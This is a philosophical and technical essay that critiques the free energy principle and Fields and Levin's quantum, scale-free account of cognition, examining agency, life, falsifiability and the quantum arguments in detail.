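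Her positive view starts from what bodies must do to keep existing. Organisms are inherently unstable, according to the summary of her 2025 book in MIT Learn's *A Drive to Survive* (2026). A pendulum's rod and weight are there whether or not it returns to rest, but a body has to keep rebuilding the parts that regulate it. In The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, she draws on the idea of constraint closure. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as a membrane holds enzymes together. Closure means these structures depend on one another for their upkeep, as when the enzymes help make the lipids that renew the membrane. If the loop breaks, the cell falls apart, so some outcomes are good or bad for the cell itself.

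Nave's objection is to Friston's principle, but it also applies to Fields's version, perhaps with more force. In his version, a system persists if it stays separable, which requires only a weak interaction and a short enough time. A stone lying still meets that condition. Fields and colleagues also describe a small trivial agent that meets a larger system, aligns its basis with the larger system's to reduce its prediction error, and ends up entangled with it. Their example is a photon that loses its identity as a thing when an atom absorbs it. Measured by prediction error, this outcome is a success, but an organism absorbed by its surroundings would be dead.

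Fields can reply by distinguishing computation from self-maintenance, as he does in the interview. He says molecules compute, though they can't rebuild themselves from their own components. His laptop also computes, but it doesn't produce and maintain itself, so it isn't what Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoietic. He could then accept most of what Nave says about life and still call the laptop cognitive. She would answer that nothing matters to the laptop, and the distinction alone doesn't address that objection.

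Fields also doesn't always keep to it. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, he says that any system that persists must keep its boundary intact and so must be autopoietic in effect. That would include the laptop. Fields and Levin write that any persistent, bounded system that interacts with its environment must be autocatalytic "by construction". But a block of granite doesn't make granite, and if the word applies to it anyway, the word no longer describes what Nave was talking about.

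They have a better answer to the objection that computers aren't alive because they can't sustain or reproduce themselves. Viruses and most domestic animals, they reply, also rely on others to do so. This is a good reason to think that self-production comes in degrees. But a cow that depends on a farmer for hay still digests the hay and rebuilds its own tissue, whereas a laptop doesn't use its electricity to rebuild itself.

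### Cells and the future

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, argues that a system becomes an agent when it controls future states. In the same conversation, he compares elementary particles to the vortices that form in a bathtub. A vortex lasts because its motion happens to sustain itself, and forming one takes no intelligence. Molecules are a little more elastic and spring back when squeezed. Cells model possible futures and act to stay stable across them, which is why Bach calls them agents.

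The cell is the smallest agent he knows of, but he doesn't tie agency to its chemistry. He can imagine storm systems on Jupiter becoming intelligent before the first cell formed, because cells are so complicated. He would test a storm by simulating it from physical principles and checking whether its behaviour departs so far from the simulation that one has to assume the storm has memory and a model of the future.

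Fields agrees that planning requires some complexity, but won't say how much. He warns that what looks like a simple particle at our scale may be complicated at its own. This is a fair reason not to confidently deny that particles plan, but it gives no reason to think they do. He also suggests that an ideal test would measure a system's ability to act on its environment for its own future benefit. This is close to what Bach and Nave want, and nobody has shown that an electron passes such a test.

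In the conversation, Levin gives a harder case, a simple system that constantly releases a substance that repels it. If it gets stuck in a dead end of a maze, the repellent builds up and drives it out. The system uses the trail as a crude memory to solve a problem, but nothing it does requires a model of the future. Cases like this make a sharp threshold look unlikely. They also show that researchers can study systems in the middle of the range without settling whether electrons are cognitive.

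### Evolution

Veit and Browning's complaint that nobody has connected free energy with fitness also applies to agency. Biologists usually explain the purpose of an organism's behaviour by what selection favoured in its ancestors. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies has not kept itself in its usual states for long, but it has done what salmon evolved to do. An account based only on persistence cannot easily explain why this is a success.

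Fields and colleagues suggest treating Darwinian evolution as the variation and selection of QRFs, but admit that a fully satisfactory account "remains to be developed". Fields and Levin add that reproduction is a natural way to reduce free energy, because an environment that contains a copy of oneself is usually more predictable. But copies also compete for food and mates, and predictability doesn't explain the heritable differences in reproductive success that selection works on.

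Their better reply is that synthetic biologists now build living systems that have no evolutionary history in their present form and yet seem to solve new problems. If so, an agent doesn't need ancestors of its own kind. But the cells in these systems have a long history of selection, so the examples count against a strict historical requirement without showing that evolution is irrelevant.

### The comments on "Thoughts and thinkers"

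Fields and Levin (2025) argue in *Thoughts and thinkers* that an information-theoretic approach makes "objects" and "processes" interchangeable at every scale. A thinker would then be a lasting pattern, much as a thought is, and other patterns might also be agents. Fields and Levin recommend communicating with living systems through interfaces suited to their scale, rather than manipulating their components.

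*Balancing objects and processes* (2025), a comment in the same journal, praises the ambition but defends discrete categories as practical tools in both cognitive science and biology. A gene can be a molecule in one model and part of a regulatory network in another, and biologists benefit from keeping both. The distinction between objects and processes may organise knowledge well even if people impose it. Similarly, the distinction between "cognitive" and "non-cognitive" may be worth keeping even if it is blurred, though the comment doesn't discuss whether things like rocks think.

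In *Thinkers Without Thoughts*, Dodig Crnkovic (2025) offers an alternative that she calls info-computational. Such approaches generally understand cognition in terms of how living systems, including single cells, are organised. This is far broader than the traditional focus on brains, but it keeps the link between cognition and life that Fields and Levin want to loosen.

Fields and Levin do not seem to have published a reply. The Levin Lab's list of *Peer-Reviewed Papers*, which runs into 2026, includes both of their 2025 articles but no reply to these criticisms. It does include a reply that Levin and others wrote to comments on an earlier article in the same journal.

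### What a graded notion can mark

People have used "cognition" to separate things that learn, remember, make mistakes and plan from things that don't. A graded notion of cognition can preserve this distinction if the grades measure those abilities. The 2022 paper grades systems by how interesting their choices are "from our human perspective", which has no unit and depends on the observer. A single ranking may not exist anyway. Fields says in the interview that a cell would be dumb in his environment and he would be dumb in the cell's. He also says it is unclear whether a society is more intelligent than its members.

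Fields and Levin offer a more useful, instrumentalist measure, which places a system on the spectrum of agency according to how much researchers gain by applying the tools of behavioural and cognitive science to it. A researcher can try to train a cell or a gene network, for example, and see whether treating it as a learner leads to better predictions or new therapies.

Some things score nothing by that measure, though. Treating an electron as a learner adds nothing to what physics already predicts about it. Fields and Levin themselves say that regarding the large-scale patterns of the Solar System as communication fails the test. The measure supports their case for looking for cognition in cells, tissues and perhaps simple chemical systems, where biologists may have missed it, but it doesn't support the claim that everything that persists is cognitive, which their research on cells doesn't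 need.

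## Whether the framework can be tested

Colombo and Wright, in *First principles in the life sciences*, note that the free energy principle has gone by many names, including a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. The label matters because observations can refute a natural law but not a definition. To find out what kind of claim it is, they rebuild the case for Friston's principle as an argument in five steps:

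1. A system behaves adaptively if it stays in a non-equilibrium steady state and acts on its surroundings to avoid abrupt changes of state, such as melting.
2. A system behaves adaptively only if it keeps its vital variables, such as temperature, within bounds.
3. Acting to avoid abrupt changes in a steady state amounts to the same thing as keeping the vital variables within bounds.
4. A system keeps those variables within bounds exactly when it minimizes the average surprisal of its sensory states.
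5. A system that minimizes average surprisal also minimizes free energy.

It would follow that anything that maintains itself must minimize free energy.

Colombo and Wright point out that step 4 and half of step 3 are stipulations. No measurement of an animal's temperature could show that either is wrong.

Step 5 is a mathematical claim, and it is doubtful as it stands. Free energy is surprisal plus a divergence, so an animal whose observations are unsurprising can still have high free energy if its beliefs are bad enough. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, but a divergence of 1.5 bits would bring the free energy to 1.65 bits, which is more than the 1.32 bits that the animal that heard the rustle started with. Colombo and Wright mention a reviewer's suggestion that Friston's side may prefer the converse, that minimizing free energy is enough to minimize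 average surprisal. But that would make the argument invalid, because minimizing free energy would be one way to persist and not a requirement.

Steven Byrnes calls the free energy principle an "unfalsifiable tautology". If it holds by definition for anything that keeps its bodily integrity, we can't use it to conclude that organisms learn about their environments. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment would satisfy the principle even though it had nothing to learn.

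### Principles and models

Friston accepts much of this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action. Physicists use that principle to derive equations of motion by finding the path along which a quantity called the action is stationary. It provides what one needs to simulate a particular throw of a ball, but it doesn't tell anyone how to throw one. Similarly, a researcher can combine the free energy principle with a generative model, which specifies how hidden causes produce what a particular organism senses. The paper says that committing to such a model means committing to a falsifiable theory.

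*On Bayesian mechanics* makes the same distinction more generally. A principle is a mathematical structure that has no empirical content until someone links its terms to observable things.

This is a reasonable account of how scientists use abstract principles, but if a model's failure isn't evidence against the principle, its success isn't evidence for the principle either. A neuroscientist who predicts eye movements well with a particular generative model has evidence only for that model. The principle may have helped to suggest the model, but that would only show that the principle is useful.

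The comparison with least action is also too generous to the free energy principle. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, the use of least action in physics includes a claim that could have been false, because not every dynamical system can be derived from an action. If most physical systems couldn't be, least action would have been a mathematical curiosity. The *Walkthrough* suggests Noether's theorem as a closer comparison. It links symmetries to conserved quantities, so that a system whose laws don't change over time conserves energy. Because it is a theorem, it can't be false, though it may not apply to a given system.

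*On Bayesian mechanics* goes a little further than this, calling it a "striking empirical fact" that all physical systems appear to conform to the mechanics derived from such principles. An empirical fact could have been otherwise, so anyone who relies on this one is making a claim about the world, and the distinction between principles and models doesn't exempt that claim from testing.

The principle also does not predict how a system will behave. The *Walkthrough* notes that researchers have to know a system's dynamics before they can identify its free energy. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, say that the mechanics built on the principle formalizes the truism that on average systems do what they do on average. The formal version rules out no more than the truism does, though formalizing a truism can still be worthwhile.

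The classical principle can be tested in one way, by checking whether it applies to the systems it was meant for. The *Walkthrough* lists demanding conditions, including a steady state for the system and its environment together and a Markov blanket between them. Organisms age and die, so none is in a true steady state. X-rays reach neurons without passing through the senses, which a strict Markov blanket would not allow. Researchers can ask whether a brain meets the conditions closely enough. If it doesn't, the principle doesn't apply to what it was meant to explain, even though the mathematics is sound.

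### From prediction error to unitarity

Fields's version gives up most of this test. It needs no steady state as a premise, only separability, and Fields and colleagues conclude that any quantum system "must" behave in accord with the principle. Their reason is that it is "asymptotically equivalent" to unitarity. The argument concerns what happens as a system A's prediction error goes to zero:

1. Prediction error comes from noise and from insufficient learning. If A learns perfectly, only noise remains, and A can remove it only by aligning its QRFs with those of its partner B.
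2. B's QRF is a quantum computation that no finite string of bits can fully specify. Only the same QRF could predict it perfectly, so zero error requires A's QRF to match B's exactly.
3. If A and B were separable, A would then have to contain an exact copy of the quantum state that implements B's QRF. The no-cloning theorem forbids this.
4. So as the error goes to zero, A and B become entangled.
5. Unitary evolution also drives the parts of an isolated system towards entanglement.
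6. The free energy principle and unitarity are therefore asymptotically equivalent, and every quantum system must obey both.

If this worked, the free energy principle would be falsifiable. In some variants of quantum theory, wave functions physically collapse, which breaks unitarity, so evidence for collapse would also count against the principle. But the principle would make no predictions beyond those physicists already draw from unitarity.

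The argument has gaps at several steps. The objections below rest on standard quantum theory and not on a published critique.

### Prediction without copying

Step 2 doesn't fit the paper's definition of prediction error as the distance between A's learned table of probabilities and the true one. Suppose B sets a bit by what amounts to a fair coin toss, so the true table gives 0.5 for each result. Once A has learned those numbers, its error is zero, even though it can't predict any individual toss and shares nothing with the coin. Noise with stable statistics therefore adds nothing to the error once A has learned them. For step 2 to work, "error" would have to mean failure to predict individual outcomes.

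In a more formal version of the argument, Fields and colleagues represent each QRF by a diagram from category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. They argue that A's and B's diagrams become identical as the error vanishes. But they introduce these diagrams as an "implementation-independent" language for specifying what a QRF computes. Identical diagrams would show that A and B compute the same function, which they could do without being in the same quantum state, just as two calculators with different circuits can add in the same way.

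The no-cloning theorem doesn't fill the gap. A copying machine would have to turn |ψ⟩|0⟩ into |ψ⟩|ψ⟩ for every state ψ. Unitary evolution preserves the overlap between any two states, but copying would change an overlap of s to s². The machine therefore works only if s = s², which means that s is 0 or 1, so no machine can copy states that partly overlap.

The no-cloning theorem rules out a universal copier of unknown states. It doesn't stop two separate systems from being in the same state, as two qubits are when both point up. Fields could reply that A has to get its copy by interacting with B, whose state is unknown, and that the theorem does apply to this process. But then the conclusion should be that A never reaches zero error. Entanglement wouldn't help, because in a Bell state neither qubit has a pure state of its own to copy, and measuring either one gives two equally likely results.

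### What a shared limit proves

In mathematics, two quantities are asymptotically equivalent if their ratio tends to one. Having the same limit is a much weaker relation. The sequences 1/n and 1/2ⁿ both tend to zero, but at n = 10 the first is already about a hundred times the second, and the ratio keeps growing.

It is weaker for physical principles too. A device that discards whatever state two qubits are in and leaves them in a Bell state always produces maximal entanglement, but it violates unitarity because it destroys the information about their original state. Two qubits that never interact evolve unitarily but never become entangled.

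The argument also doesn't establish its conclusion that every quantum system obeys the free energy principle. At best, it shows that vanishing prediction error and unitary evolution would each lead to entanglement. Fields and colleagues would need to show that unitary evolution reduces prediction error. Measuring one particle of a Bell state gives a result as random as a coin toss, which suggests that growing entanglement can make individual results less predictable.

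### Whether entanglement keeps growing

Fields and colleagues say that as time goes to infinity, unitary evolution drives entanglement to its maximum for every division of an isolated system into two parts. A pair of qubits is enough to show that this isn't generally true. Let the interaction energy be +ħg when the two bits match and −ħg when they differ, and start each qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. At time t the joint state consists of two matched pairs with weights

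(1 + |cos 2gt|) / 2 and (1 − |cos 2gt|) / 2.

At t = 0 the weights are 1 and 0, so the entanglement entropy is zero. It rises to 1 bit at gt = π/4, falls back to zero at gt = π/2, and keeps repeating this cycle. If both qubits start in 0 instead, the same interaction never entangles them.

Larger systems behave less simply, but the quantum recurrence theorem also applies to them. An isolated system with finitely many dimensions and a fixed Hamiltonian repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. The paper assumes that all its state spaces are finite-dimensional. So if A and B start out separable, they will eventually be almost separable again, and their entanglement can't settle at the maximum.

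The words "every division" cause a separate problem, because no state is maximally entangled under every decomposition, even for a moment. Entanglement depends on the decomposition, and any pure state of a divisible system is a product state under some decomposition.

One can still make the weaker claim that a large system that starts separable will usually become strongly entangled and stay that way for any period that matters in practice. For a fixed division of a large system, nearly all states are highly entangled. In a random state of eleven qubits, for example, the entanglement between one qubit and the other ten is on average only about a thousandth of a bit below the 1-bit maximum. For anything the size of a cell, the time before it nearly returns to its starting state is vastly longer than the age of the universe. But the claim depends on the system's size, interactions and starting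 state, and unitarity alone doesn't determine any of these.

### Staying separate and merging

Friston calls the behaviour by which a thing keeps itself in existence "self-evidencing". Fields and colleagues say that for quantum systems this is logically equivalent to separability. They also say that the free energy principle identifies self-evidencing with minimizing prediction error, and that minimizing prediction error eventually leads to entanglement. Since entangled systems are not separable, a thing that fully minimized its prediction error would no longer exist as a separate thing.

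The paper acknowledges that a perfect predictor in the quantum theory "becomes indistinguishable from the environment it is predicting", because the theory has no background space to keep the two apart. In the classical theory, a perfect predictor moves in step with its environment but remains distinct from it, because they occupy different regions of space.

Fields can avoid a contradiction by pointing out that this is only a limit. According to the paper, systems in practice reach the best feasible predictions rather than perfect ones, and they may trade separability against entanglement. But the paper gives no rule for how close to the limit a particular system should get. A cell that stays separate from its surroundings conforms to the principle because it is maintaining itself, and a photon absorbed by an atom conforms because it is approaching the limit. Unless the theory specifies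 in advance how entangled a system should be after a given time, it is compatible with both outcomes and anything in between.

Measuring the error would be difficult as well. The principle covers every QRF that A can deploy, but according to the paper, A's choice of QRF leaves no trace on the boundary. By Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computer programs, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system implements a given QRF. Experiments are still possible, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every system. A biologist could propose that a certain bacterium uses a certain QRF, work out how it should respond to salt, and check. That would test a model of the bacterium, which is the kind of test Friston had already described in his reply.

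### Two predictions about organisms

Fields and colleagues make two predictions that experiments could provide evidence for or against. One is that the molecular machinery inside cells uses quantum coherence (a system's capacity to stay in a superposition) for computation and memory. The other is that interacting organisms trade classical communication against entanglement, so their behaviour should violate the Bell and Leggett-Garg inequalities.

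For the first, they cite findings that the energy budgets of organisms are orders of magnitude too small for purely classical computation at the molecular scale. A rough calculation shows how such a shortfall can arise. At body temperature, irreversibly recording one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human cell uses around 3 × 10⁻¹² watts, enough to record about a billion bits a second. The paper estimates that heat disperses at this scale in roughly 50 femtoseconds (50 millionths of a billionth of a second). Refreshing a single bit that often would take 20 trillion recordings a second, which would require 20,000 times the power the cell uses.

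But this kind of shortfall doesn't show that the cell computes by quantum means. Molecules in a sealed flask of warm water jostle one another on similar timescales without a power supply. The minimum energy requirement applies to irreversible records, not to every molecular movement, and cells may keep far fewer records than the calculation assumes.

The second prediction needs careful experiments. A Bell inequality limits how strongly measurements on two separated systems can be correlated if each result depends only on local causes. In the most common version, a certain sum of correlations can't exceed 2, whereas entangled particles can reach about 2.83. The limit assumes that neither system can signal to the other during the test. Two cells that exchange chemicals could exceed it by classical means if one signalled to the other which stimulus it had received.

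A Leggett-Garg inequality sets a similar limit for one system measured at different times. It assumes that measuring the system doesn't disturb it, which is hard to guarantee for an animal that remembers the previous trial. Fields and colleagues say that violating either inequality indicates entanglement, but a single qubit can violate a Leggett-Garg inequality without being entangled with anything beforehand.

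The authors themselves described both predictions in 2022 as "largely untested". No one had conclusively shown a violation of either inequality in a biological system. Researchers still disputed what entanglement contributed even to photosynthesis, where the case for quantum effects was relatively well established. Experiments had found that people's responses can depend on context in a way that resembles quantum measurement, but it was unclear whether the effect was quantum or only "quantum-like".

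Fields and colleagues attributed the limited evidence for quantum coherence in biology to technical difficulty and the habit of treating large systems as classical. They also suspected that biologists dismiss real coherence effects as noise. That may be true, and they rightly asked for experiments designed to look for coherence. But if biologists do dismiss these effects as noise, a failure to find coherence in existing data would be only weak evidence against it.

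### What a negative result would refute

If well-designed experiments found no useful coherence in cells and no violations between organisms, the results would count against the two predictions and the energy-budget argument, but not against the free energy principle. The paper applies the principle to every quantum system, including trivial agents that satisfy it without processing any information. A cell that computed classically would satisfy it too. The predictions also assume that evolution has found ways to exploit coherence in warm, wet and crowded conditions, and that assumption could be false even if the rest of the framework were true.

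A positive result would be a major discovery in biology, but it wouldn't provide much support for the principle either. Quantum theory already allows organisms to use coherence, and Fields and colleagues acknowledge that many others suggested this before them, on grounds that didn't involve free energy.
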